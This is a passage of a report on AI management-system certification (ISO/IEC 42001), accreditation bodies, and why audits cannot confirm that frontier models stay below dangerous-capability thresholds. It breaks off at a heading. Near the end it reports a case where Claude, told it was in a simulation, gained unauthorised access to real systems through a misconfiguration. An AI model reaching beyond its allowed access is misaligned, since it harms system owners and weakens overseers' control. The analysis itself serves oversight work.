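Cross-border recognition of AI certificates is less settled. JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that promotes the digital economy, reported in March that the Asia-Pacific group had decided to work on mutual recognition for AI management systems. This suggests the group had not yet finished evaluating its members' work in this field.

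A month earlier DQS (2026), a German certifier, had announced that certificates it issues under its ANAB accreditation are recognised internationally through IAF's arrangement. IAF had closed by then, but its successor had taken over the arrangement. DQS may be right in a general sense, because the arrangement covers broad fields such as the certification of management systems. But ANAB's recognition in such a field does not show that foreign evaluators have looked at how it assesses certifiers of AI.

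### The first accreditations for AI

ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, a month after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. Fifteen certifiers had applied by that August, according to ANSI's post *ISO/IEC 42001*. Schellman (2024), an American audit firm, announced on 24 September that it was the first to receive ANAB's accreditation, and A-LIGN (2024) announced its own accreditation a month later.

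The Dutch programme began when three companies approached RvA around December 2023. RvA's *Our customer awareness*, part of its annual report, dates the first two accreditations to January 2025, but BSI (2024) announced its RvA accreditation on 9 December 2024. RvA may have decided in December and completed the formalities in January, but neither organisation explains the difference. DNV, a Norwegian certifier, also holds RvA's accreditation and describes itself as one of the first.

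UKAS moved more slowly and on a larger scale. In September 2025 it had seven certifiers close to the end of its pilot and twelve more in a second group, and it was witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. TÜV NORD received its UKAS and RvA accreditations together at a ceremony in January 2026, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March. LRQA, also in the pilot's first group, has since been accredited too. UKAS has now closed the pilot and handles applications routinely, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

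In Japan, ISMS-AC waited for ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, and opened its accreditation programme on 8 July 2025, the day after the standard was published. It accredited its first two certifiers on 14 January 2026 (ISMS-AC, 2026).

Most of the claims to be "first" are compatible because they refer to different accreditation bodies. Schellman was first with ANAB, and its September 2024 announcement is the earliest described here. BSI was first with UKAS, and BSI (2026) later claimed to be the first to hold accreditation from all three of ANAB, UKAS and RvA. JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation* reports that Intertek SAI Global was the first certifier accredited under the joint scheme of Australia and New Zealand, and presents this only as a regional first.

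In September 2026 techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026) wrongly described the Australian firm as one of four certification bodies in the world with the accreditation. ANAB, UKAS and RvA had accredited more than four between them by then. The figure may refer to certifiers that JASANZ has accredited.

Being first is weak evidence of a certifier's quality, because the earliest certifiers had the least guidance and their assessors had never watched this kind of audit.

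### What the early certifiers were assessed against

Schellman, A-LIGN and the first Dutch group all gained accreditation before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. The general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, already applied to them, but no published international standard specified what an auditor of AI management had to know. Accreditation bodies filled the gap in different ways. Some, including Canada's and Singapore's, used drafts of ISO/IEC 42006. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes Canada's approach, and the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* sets out Singapore's terms.

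| Accreditation body | Basis at the start | Later basis |
|---|---|---|
| ANAB (United States) | ISO/IEC 17021-1, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out | ISO/IEC 42006:2025 and ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59 |
| Standards Council of Canada | Draft of ISO/IEC 42006 | Published edition for new applicants, with the first certifier moving across |
| Singapore Accreditation Council | Final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 | Published edition, under the terms of the launch |
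| ISMS-AC (Japan) | Published ISO/IEC 42006 | No change |
| UKAS (United Kingdom) | ISO/IEC 17021-1, the only standard for certifiers in its notice about BSI | ISO/IEC 42006 as well |
| NABCB (India) | Draft of ISO/IEC 42006 until the final version came out | Published edition, named in its criteria since April 2026 |

ANAB's current list comes from its document titled *ISO/IEC 42001*. The British row is a little surprising, because UKAS announced BSI's accreditation four months after ISO/IEC 42006 came out. UKAS had started its pilot under the general standard and apparently finished it under that standard too.

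India's NABCB was also slow to update its criteria. The January 2026 edition of its *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* still provided for use of the draft until the final version appeared, although the final version had been out for six months. The only recorded change in that edition was NABCB's office address. The April 2026 edition dropped the reference to the draft.

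Certifiers with early accreditations now have to move to ISO/IEC 42006, but ANAB, UKAS and the Canadian body give no firm deadline in their programme descriptions. NABCB lists a transition policy specifically for the standard. In comparable cases, ANSI reported that information security certifiers had 24 months to adopt their revised standard, and an IAS policy (2026) gives bodies that certify people 36 months to adopt theirs. A 24-month period for ISO/IEC 42006, counted from publication, would end in July 2027.

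When certifiers move to its new privacy standard, UKAS does a desk review of their gap analysis and evidence, including training records, and visits their head office only if it has serious concerns. If UKAS handles ISO/IEC 42006 in the same way, certifiers could move to the new competence rules mostly through a document review. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from 2024 or early 2025 came from an accredited audit if the certifier was accredited by then, but the auditors may not have met the minimum competence requirements in ISO/IEC 42006, which had not yet been published.

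### Certificates for auditors, and certificates with no accreditation

Individual auditors can also be certified. Bodies that certify people work to ISO/IEC 17024, and accreditation bodies check that their examinations are sound and their decisions impartial. On 18 August 2026, UKAS extended PECB's accreditation to cover ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for lead auditors and for lead implementers, who set up management systems (PECB, 2026). PECB claims to be the first body UKAS has accredited for this. TRECCERT claims that its scheme, accredited by ANAB, was the first of its kind in the world to be accredited by any national body. TRECCERT's announcement is undated, so it is unclear which accreditation came first, but PECB's claim could be true either way because it concerns only UKAS.

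PECB describes its accreditation as covering people who implement and audit "AI systems", but the standard behind both certificates, ISO/IEC 42001, is about AI management systems. The difference matters to anyone hiring an auditor for a frontier developer. A good examination can show that someone knows the standard and how to plan an audit. It can't show that they understand elicitation or dangerous-capability tests unless it covers them, and neither PECB nor TRECCERT mentions these topics. TRECCERT's examination is online, with remote supervision, and its standard price is 699 euros. PECB's accreditation is under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, which ISO and IEC replaced in March 2026, so PECB will have to move to the new edition.

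A certifier can also issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. Sometimes it does so shortly before announcing that it has been accredited. BSI certified KPMG Australia in November 2024, a month before announcing its first accreditation for the standard, and A-LIGN issued its first certificate in September 2024, a month before announcing its accreditation. Some of these early certificates are unavoidable, because the accreditation body's assessor needs to watch the certifier carry out a real audit.

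Other certifiers may never seek accreditation. BSI has warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, and Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certifier accredited in Canada, has cautioned against cheap offers from unaccredited certifiers. Both firms sell accredited certification, so they gain if customers heed the warnings. The warnings are still fair, because no outsider has examined whether an unaccredited certifier's auditors are competent or whether it also sells advice to the clients it certifies.

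A certifier accredited only in another field, such as quality management, is harder for a buyer to judge because it may truthfully call itself an accredited certification body. The buyer has to check the scope of the accreditation, which can take some effort. The IAS certificate described above, for example, refers the reader to a separate document for the services it covers.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

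The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives accreditation bodies a second public role. Some high-risk AI systems need an assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, before their makers may sell them in the EU. Each state has a notifying authority, which may let the national accreditation body assess applicants for designation. Applicants do not need accreditation, but the Commission and the other member states have only two weeks to object to an applicant with an accreditation certificate, compared with two months for one that relies on other evidence.

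Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not make a certifier a notified body. RvA described its pilot as separate from the AI Act. A notified body examines the technical documentation of a particular AI system and, unlike a certifier of management systems, must carry out adequate tests itself if the maker's tests do not satisfy it.

The system has been slow to start. RvA was preparing in 2024 for accreditation under the Act, and the Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025. But in November 2025 BSI, one of the largest certifiers in the field, was still being evaluated for designation. That same month the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. They would then begin by December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such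 as medical devices. A postponement would give applicants more time but leave them with fewer customers in the meantime.

Even a full set of notified bodies would not examine whether a frontier model has crossed a capability threshold. The Act defines high-risk systems by their intended use, and for most of the listed uses the maker may do the assessment itself. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter, which requires developers of the most capable ones to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks under the Commission's supervision, but does not require them to use a notified body.

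If a company built a tool for reading X-rays on top of a frontier model, a notified body would examine whether the tool reads X-rays safely. It would have little reason to test whether the underlying model could also break into a hardened computer network, because that is outside the tool's intended use.

### What an assessor can see at a witnessed audit

The three auditors in the previous section's example have never tested a model for dangerous capabilities. An assessor from the accreditation body now goes with them to the frontier developer.

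While watching an audit, the assessor will notice if the auditors accept a manager's word that a safety committee approved a release and never ask for the minutes. The assessor will also notice if they leave early, recommend a specific solution or write up a failure without naming the requirement. The files at the certifier's office may show that it allowed too few days or used an auditor who had recently advised the client. These are common ways for an audit to go wrong, and nobody checks an unaccredited certifier for them.

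But the assessor sees only a few audits, and the certifier knows which ones, so it can send its best people. Even if it doesn't, a small sample can easily miss poor audits. If one in ten of a certifier's audits is poor and the assessor watches two chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one poor audit is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or about one in five. With five watched audits, it rises to about two in five. Both figures assume that the assessor recognises any poor audit it watches.

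It also matters which client the assessor watches the certifier audit. NABCB has decided not to divide its AI accreditation into sectors, whereas accreditation for quality management usually covers named industries. An assessor could watch a certifier audit a shop that uses a chatbot, and no sector limit would then stop the accredited certifier from auditing a frontier developer. NABCB does expect certifiers to define their own technical areas that reflect the risk and complexity of the client's AI. An assessor can use those definitions to challenge an unsuitable team, but only if the certifier wrote them carefully enough.

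Even an assessor who watched the audit in person would miss other problems. The assessor will probably not see test results that the developer has withheld from the auditors, and an assessor who knows nothing about elicitation will miss the same flaws in a test that the auditors miss. The outside specialists that UKAS hired could help find such flaws if they know this kind of testing and not just AI in general.

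A weak procedure is even harder for the assessor to challenge, because the assessor is evaluating the auditors, not the developer. If the auditors correctly confirm that the developer followed its own rule on the number of attempts, they have carried out a competent audit, however low that number is.

The Canadian pilot encountered a general form of this problem. According to Sartoretto, one of its main lessons was that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general, and that in higher-risk settings it should be paired with a scheme for the sector or application, with testable criteria and rules for sampling. Forestry and food safety already have such schemes. They make witnessing more precise, because the assessor can compare what the auditors did with what the scheme required. A scheme for frontier developers could require the auditors to check, for every capability threshold, which tools the model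 had, how many attempts it made and who judged those to be enough. An assessor who saw the auditors skip that check could record a failing against the certifier.

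## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate say about an AI developer?

Without a scheme of that kind, auditors can check a frontier developer only against ISO/IEC 42001 and the developer's own rules. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as the ISO standards for quality and information security. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), Clauses 4 to 10 set out the requirements for the management system, and Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Testing appears in the clauses on risk and measurement and in one control.

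### What the standard requires on testing

Clause 6.1 requires the developer to assess the risks of its AI. If a system could have a large effect on individuals, groups or society, the developer must also assess that impact. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how. Under this clause, a frontier developer should list biological weapons and cyberattacks as risks, judge how likely and how serious they are, and choose controls to match.

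Control A.6.2.4 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use). The organisation must document its procedures for both and specify when and how to apply them, according to *A.6.2.4*, a guide from the compliance software vendor Cyberday.

Tests for dangerous capabilities fit this control awkwardly, because developers don't intend their models to have those capabilities. A developer could specify that a model must refuse to help make nerve agents, for example, and then verify that it refuses, but that would not test whether the model is able to help.

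Clause 9.1, on monitoring and measurement, requires the organisation to determine what to measure, when to measure it, when to analyse the results, and which methods will "ensure valid results", according to a summary by the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions. The clause follows a structure shared by ISO's management standards, which has to work for a factory's defect rate as well as for a frontier model. According to the consultancy ISO 42001 Consultant, it does not prescribe specific metrics.

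The developer therefore chooses both the methods and the pass marks. Suppose it decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it scores above 60% on a set of questions about pathogens. The auditors can ask for the document that sets this figure, the name of whoever approved it and the scores of recent models. If the developer released a model that scored 65% without the safeguards, the auditors would record a nonconformity. If the developer had set the figure at 90%, the same release would have complied. The auditors could object to 90% if it contradicted the developer's own risk assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure for them to compare it with.

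Other standards may eventually narrow this freedom. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the industry group AIQI Consortium, refers readers who want evaluation methods to separate documents, such as ISO/IEC 4213, and to drafts on topics like detecting hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact). Another document, on verifying and validating AI systems, was still a final draft in 2026. Its description in ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026) uses the words "approaches" and "guidance", which suggests that it will not set pass marks either.

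### Reading a certificate line by line

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, is a typical example. It lists the client, the edition of the standard (ISO/IEC 42001:2023) and a unique number (AIMS-AU-102125). A-LIGN issued it on 21 October 2025, and it expires exactly three years later. It is based on version 1.2 of the client's statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025.

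The certificate gives the version number of the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the certificate depends on, but it does not list the controls themselves. The number is useful mainly to someone who already has the statement and wants to check that it is the right one. ISO/IEC 42006 made both the version number and the signature of an authorised person compulsory.

The scope is the most informative line on the certificate. According to NABCB's checklist, the general standard for certifiers requires the scope to describe the activities, products and services covered at each site "without being misleading or ambiguous". The scope can still be narrow. The AIQI Consortium notes that the certified "organisation" may be a single department of a larger one. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, from the accounting and advisory firm BDO, describes companies that begin with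 a core set of AI services and add others later. BDO also reports that only some companies include their internal use of AI. Leaving it out matters for frontier developers, whose staff often work with a new model before the public can.

A certificate must carry the certifier's name, address and mark. The general standard makes the accreditation body's mark optional, so a certificate without it may still be accredited, but its absence is a good reason to look the certificate up. Readers can do this in CertSearch, the international database, or in the registers that some certifiers run, such as Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, which anyone can search by company name.

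ISO/IEC 42006 requires a notice that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Sensiba's *Certificate of Registration* (2026) for ShareVault, a company that sells secure document sharing, states more directly that it "shall in no way imply" that ShareVault's products, processes or services are certified, even those within the scope. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026) for Google's quality management under ISO 9001 refers to the limits of checking by sample and disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". This is not an AI certificate, but the same limits apply to any audit that relies on samples.

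### Why the mark may not appear on a test report

Certifiers may not let clients put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or on reports of laboratory tests, calibrations or inspections. The certifier's auditors did not make the measurement in a test report and may not have looked at that test, but a reader who saw the mark on the report would naturally assume that the certifier vouched for the measurement. When a laboratory is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, by contrast, an accreditation body has assessed its competence to perform particular tests.

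The closest thing to a test report in frontier AI is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. The general standard does not mention system cards, and it is debatable whether they count as laboratory reports. Sensiba's certificate is clearer, since it forbids clients from using the mark with any document about their products or services. A developer with such a certificate could mention it on a corporate web page but could not print the mark beside a model's score on a biological weapons test.

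Clients may state on packaging that they have a certified management system if they name the standard and the certifier and do not imply that the product is certified. If a client misuses the mark, the certifier must act, and its options range from requesting a correction to withdrawing the certificate and taking legal action.

### Which frontier developers hold certificates

In an undated article from the second half of 2026, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis lists six large companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. The list does not include Meta, but Bologa does not present it as complete. She calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" but notes that it does not guarantee that Anthropic's model, Claude, cannot be misused.

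AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024, and Google Cloud announced its own a month later (Manfra, 2024). Anthropic (2025) followed on 13 January. OpenAI lists its certificate on its *Security & privacy* page but gives no date for it. The table shows how each company describes its certificate.

| Company | Certifier and accreditation | Scope in the company's description |
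|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Schellman, accredited by ANAB | "our AI management system", with no list of products or models |
| OpenAI | Neither named | "consumer and business AI products and models", as an AI producer and provider |
| Google | Described as accredited, but neither named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| AWS | Schellman, accredited by ANAB | Named services: at first Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |

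OpenAI describes the widest scope. It includes models as well as products and identifies OpenAI as a producer, so it apparently extends to how OpenAI builds its models. AWS's announced scope is much narrower. It lists services such as Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Amazon also builds its own models, but the list does not include their development.

The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to establish. The company's announcement refers readers to its Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products and directs consumer Claude users to a different page, which suggests a commercial focus but does not confirm it. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certification without describing its scope.

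OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about ISO/IEC 42001. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products fall under six other audit programmes, including ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Its *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards to which OpenAI's products are certified, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. These omissions are more likely to result from poor upkeep than from the lack of a certificate, since the security page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge and Bologa also counts OpenAI among the holders. But a customer who wanted to know whether the certifier was accredited would have to ask.

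Under the general standard, a certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, except in rare cases such as a security concern. Customers who want the exact wording of the scope of Anthropic's certificate can therefore ask Schellman, the certifier, as well as Anthropic.

The AWS, Google and Anthropic certificates all predate ISO/IEC 42006, though later surveillance audits may have been stricter than the first audits. AWS reported that in November 2025, a year after it was certified, it passed its first surveillance audit "with no findings", which means that the auditors recorded no problems in what they sampled.

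### How the developers describe their certificates

The general standard forbids a client to suggest that the certifier has certified a product, a service or a process. Manfra followed this rule in 2024 by announcing that Google Cloud had gained certification "for our AI management system". Google's current *ISO/IEC 42001* compliance page follows it less closely, stating that Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app "are certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant". A reader could easily conclude that an outsider had examined the Gemini app and found it safe, but the page also explains that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

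AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page says that the certificate covers AWS's process for managing AI across a specified set of services, and that customers do not become certified by using those services.

OpenAI also carefully refers to a management system that covers products and models, rather than to certified models. But its page lists the certificate under "Our accreditations". Any accreditation would belong to the certifier, which the page does not name.

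Anthropic's announcement describes the certificate as "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Apart from the word "comprehensive", that is close to what a certifier confirms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book-length survey, similarly describes a certificate as evidence of a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks, which does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

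The announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the "key elements" of the framework. The certificate supports the claim that Anthropic has testing procedures and that auditors found them in use. It does not establish how rigorous the tests are, because Anthropic chose the methods and the criteria.

### Does the scope include the developer's safety framework?

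Anthropic's main safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds for risks such as chemical and biological weapons. A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, explains how the company meets legal requirements such as SB 53, California's law on frontier models. In July 2026, Anthropic described both documents on a page of its Transparency Hub and, further down, called its certifications "independent validation of our risk frameworks". Anthropic never states there that auditors validated the scaling policy, but someone reading the page from top to bottom would probably assume they had.

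The auditors may well have at least looked at Anthropic's scaling policy, since the scope has to include all significant risks relevant to the AI system. If Claude is in scope, its possible use for building weapons is surely a significant risk, and the policy is the obvious document for an auditor to request. Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that the certification "builds on" earlier work that included the policy. The same argument applies to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, perhaps more strongly, because OpenAI explicitly includes its models in the scope.

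On the other hand, a scope that centres on commercial services could lead auditors to concentrate on privacy, bias and reliability, which most business customers worry about. The developer could also assign catastrophic risk to a separate team with separate procedures. This seems especially possible at Google, where the *Frontier Safety Framework* belongs to Google DeepMind, while the certificate covers cloud products and an app.

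The statement of applicability might help settle the question, but none of these developers has published one for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's Trust Portal lists a document called "ISO SoA" without identifying the standard. The document probably belongs to one of the certificates the portal names. Only the developer can release the statement, because a certifier must keep confidential whatever the client has not made public. Even a published statement might not be enough, because an entry showing that the developer applies control A.6.2.4 would confirm that it has a procedure for verification and validation, but not that the procedure covers tests for biological weapons.

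Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and revised the scaling policy in February 2026, so the auditors who certified the company by January 2025 cannot have examined either text. Surveillance auditors may have done so since, but they do not have to cover the whole management system each year. A customer who relies on the certificate for this purpose would need to ask Anthropic which version of the policy the auditors last saw, and whether they traced any threshold decision from the test records to the final approval.

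## Can such a certificate show that a capability threshold determination is valid?

The best answer Anthropic could give that customer would be that the auditors had read the current policy, picked one threshold decision, followed it from the test records to the final approval and found nothing wrong. The customer would then know that the company had kept to its procedure, but not whether the model was really below the threshold, because the auditors would not have established that the test could reveal a dangerous model.

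An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore can't show that a capability threshold determination is valid. It makes some kinds of mistake less likely, and there are good arguments that it does more than that.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A certification audit uses samples to check whether a developer's management system meets the standard and whether the developer follows its own policies.
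2. A determination is valid only if the test evidence supports the conclusion about the model.
3. A developer can faithfully follow a procedure that meets the standard and still draw a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

A certificate therefore does not show that a determination is valid, although certified developers might still make fewer bad determinations than others.

The premise about audits comes from the rules for certifiers. According to NABCB's checklist, auditors judge conformity against the management standard and the processes the client has defined. The premise about validity follows from the term's definition.

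Specialists in educational testing often examine validity by writing out each step between a score and the decision that rests on it. For a dangerous-capability test, the steps are roughly these:

- The score correctly records what the model did in the test.
- What the model did in the test is close to the most it can do on tasks of this kind.
- Tasks of this kind represent the dangerous ability.
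- An ability at this level does or does not call for the safeguards in the policy.

Auditors are good at checking whether a score matches the records and whether the company then applied its policy. But they would need knowledge of the model and the danger to judge whether the model could have scored higher, or whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

### A score of 38% and a score of 57%

A hypothetical developer's policy requires extra safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. The documented procedure gives the model a standard set of software tools, three attempts at each task and a fixed computing budget. The model solves 76 tasks, or 38%. The head of testing signs the report, a safety committee approves it, and the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards.

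A month later, an outside team tests the same model with better tools, ten times the budget and brief extra training on other hacking problems. This time it solves 114 tasks, or 57%, so the developer's determination was wrong.

The auditors' file on this decision would contain:

- the approved test procedure, with its version number
- logs showing that the testers used that version on the right model
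- results for all 200 tasks
- the signed report and the committee's minutes
- the policy that sets the threshold at 50%

Everything in the file is in order. Suppose instead that the outside team had reached only 40%, so that the determination was right. The file would contain the same documents and figures, because the developer never ran the stronger test. A clean file supports the determination only to the extent that it is more likely when the determination is right than when it is wrong. On elicitation, a clean file is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't support the determination.

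More careful statistics would not help. The developer could calculate a 95% confidence interval for its result:

38% ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200) ≈ 38% ± 7 percentage points

The interval runs from about 31% to 45%, which is below 50%, but it accounts only for chance in which tasks were included. Weak elicitation lowers the score on the whole set, so adding more tasks would narrow the interval around a score that is still too low.

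If the developer's policy defines the threshold as 50% under the documented procedure, 38% is below the threshold by definition. Someone would still have to show that a model becomes dangerous at 50% under this procedure, which raises the same problem of validity. The argument from definition would not work for OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which is based on what a model can do to hardened systems and includes no score.

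A determination can also be wrong when the score is accurate. Suppose no amount of effort gets this model above 40%, but the tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, each with one planted flaw. The policy is meant to address a patient attack on a company's network, in which the attacker gathers information for days, recovers from failed attempts and combines several minor weaknesses. A model could be mediocre at the puzzles, which often depend on obscure tricks, but good at exploiting reused passwords and unpatched software. The reverse is also possible, in which case the developer would impose safeguards on a fairly harmless model.

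The audit file would again look the same. An outsider who repeated the test would also get about 38%, and might trust the determination too much as a result.

### Do the standards ask for more than this?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to choose measurement methods that ensure valid results. This appears to defeat the argument that a certificate cannot show validity, because a developer with an invalid test has broken the standard and the auditors should have noticed. NABCB's checklist also requires every auditor to be able to apply knowledge of how an AI management system handles monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation.

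The requirement lets an auditor ask the head of testing why three attempts are enough, and record a nonconformity if nobody has an answer. But suppose the head of testing produces a memo reporting that five attempts raised the score by only one point. The memo is a documented reason, and to reject it the auditor would have to know that better tools and extra training might matter far more than additional attempts. An audit can therefore establish that the developer has an argument for its method, but judging whether the argument is good takes someone who knows the subject.

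A better objection is that the audit objectives concern results as well as methods. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditors must determine whether the management system is effective and whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for the system. If the developer's objective is to release no model above the capability threshold without safeguards, the auditors would seem to need to know whether the released model was above the threshold.

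In practice, the auditors would look at the developer's own determination, see 38% and conclude that the developer had met its objective. They have no other measurement, and the rules don't require them to make one. The general standard for certifiers treats legal compliance similarly. Auditors must determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations, but a note adds that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". In the same way, an auditor can be satisfied with how a company prepares its tax return without vouching for the amount of tax.

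The objective matters more after something has gone wrong. If the developer learned of the 57% before its next surveillance audit and did nothing, the auditors could hardly conclude that the developer had achieved its objective.

ISO/IEC 42006 also allows a certifier to expand the audit criteria by requiring other documents and including controls beyond those listed in ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier and the developer could agree that a second team, with its own tools and budget, must try to beat the first team's score before anyone signs a determination. In the example, the second team might well have reached 57% before the release. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because the certificate would then cover a procedure designed to expose poor elicitation.

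The second team could still be no better than the first, and the auditors would mainly check that the second team had done the work. Someone would also have to decide how much effort the control should require. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, which makes it hard to compare the results of different assessors. As long as such controls are voluntary and developers keep their statements of applicability private, customers can't tell which certificates include them.

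Finally, the certifier can send a technical expert with the auditors, but the expert can only advise. The certificate looks the same whether the expert was satisfied, worried or absent, so the public doesn't learn of the expert's doubts about the 38%, even if they persuade the developer to test again.

### What good records are worth

Poor records can be reason enough to reject a determination. If a developer can't show which version of a model it tested, nobody should rely on the score, however good the test was. If results for 30 of the 200 tasks are missing, the true score might be above the threshold. An auditor can find both problems without knowing anything about hacking.

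Other controls don't make a test valid, but each gives someone a chance to notice an invalid test before anyone draws a conclusion from it. Version control prevents testers from evaluating an early copy of a model while the company releases a later and more capable one. Independent sign-off requires someone who isn't responsible for the release date to review the results. An escalation rule might require a tester who sees a score of 48% to report it to the safety committee, which can then order a stronger test.

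Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which records were useful. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July reported three incidents in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

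In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no further incident of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. The incidents also matter for validity, because the actual test conditions differed from the documented ones. A model with accidental internet access may look up answers that the testers thought it had to work out. An ordinary auditor who compared the network settings with the written procedure might have caught the mistake.

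A second failure concerned safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, says that Anthropic had not noticed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter. After disclosing the gap, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, although the rating stayed no higher than "low". The rating was a judgement about overall risk, not about what a model can do, but it had depended on a control that was not working as the company believed. Checking whether controls work is a large part of an auditor's job.

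A hypothetical example shows roughly how much audits could help. Suppose developers make 100 determinations that a model is below a threshold, and 20 are wrong: eight because of mistakes that the records would reveal, and twelve because of weak elicitation or unsuitable tasks. If auditors catch half of the eight and the developers withdraw those determinations, 16 of the remaining 96 are wrong, and the error rate falls from 20% to about 17%. Catching all eight would lower it only to about 13% (12 of 92). Nobody knows the real proportions, but the larger the share of errors that comes from the tests themselves, the less a certificate can help.

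### What a substantive review looks at

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways for outsiders to check a developer's conclusion directly. They can repeat the developer's tests, review its methods or examine its whole chain of reasoning.

Repeating the test in the example would give about 38% again, unless the developer's testers had made a mistake. Replication can reveal scoring errors, or a score that shifts when someone changes a setting or rewords a prompt. It is most useful when a result falls close to a threshold.

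A review of methods would examine the choice of three attempts and whether the puzzles represent real attacks. The Forum also wants reviewers to check that a test covers multi-step planning and users with different levels of skill, and that it is set at the right difficulty. A test that is too easy gives no warning as models approach the dangerous level, while one that is too hard misses dangers that models already pose.

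A reviewer checking the reasoning would look for places where the developer treated a failure to find danger as proof that there was none. But someone would have to run a different test to discover the 57%.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what such a review can find. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, because the model was not close to doing this work fully by itself. The model did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to still be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

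METR obtained the questions and a summary of how Anthropic followed up on the answers. The table lists some of the problems METR found and indicates whether an audit of the management system would probably have found them too.

| Problem METR found | Would a certification audit find it? |
|---|---|
| One person never directly answered the main question, but Anthropic counted the response as a no | Yes, by comparing the answers with the summary |
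| The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50% | Only if a rule required finer options |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged answers that made the model look less capable | Probably not |
| Anthropic followed up with the five people whose first answers implied more risk | The records would show it, but it might break no rule |
| AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it | No |

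In the original version of its review, METR (2026) called the missing answer a significant issue. METR left this point out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Noticing that the answer was missing required careful reading but no knowledge of AI.

The answer options were a more serious problem, because someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 49%. Sixteen identical answers would therefore have been compatible with almost any probability below a half, far too wide a range to show that a risk is very low.

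METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of science. But it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish that conclusion. This is a judgement about validity, and a certifier can't tell the public that a developer reached the right answer for insufficient reasons just by granting or refusing a certificate.

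### METR's October 2026 review

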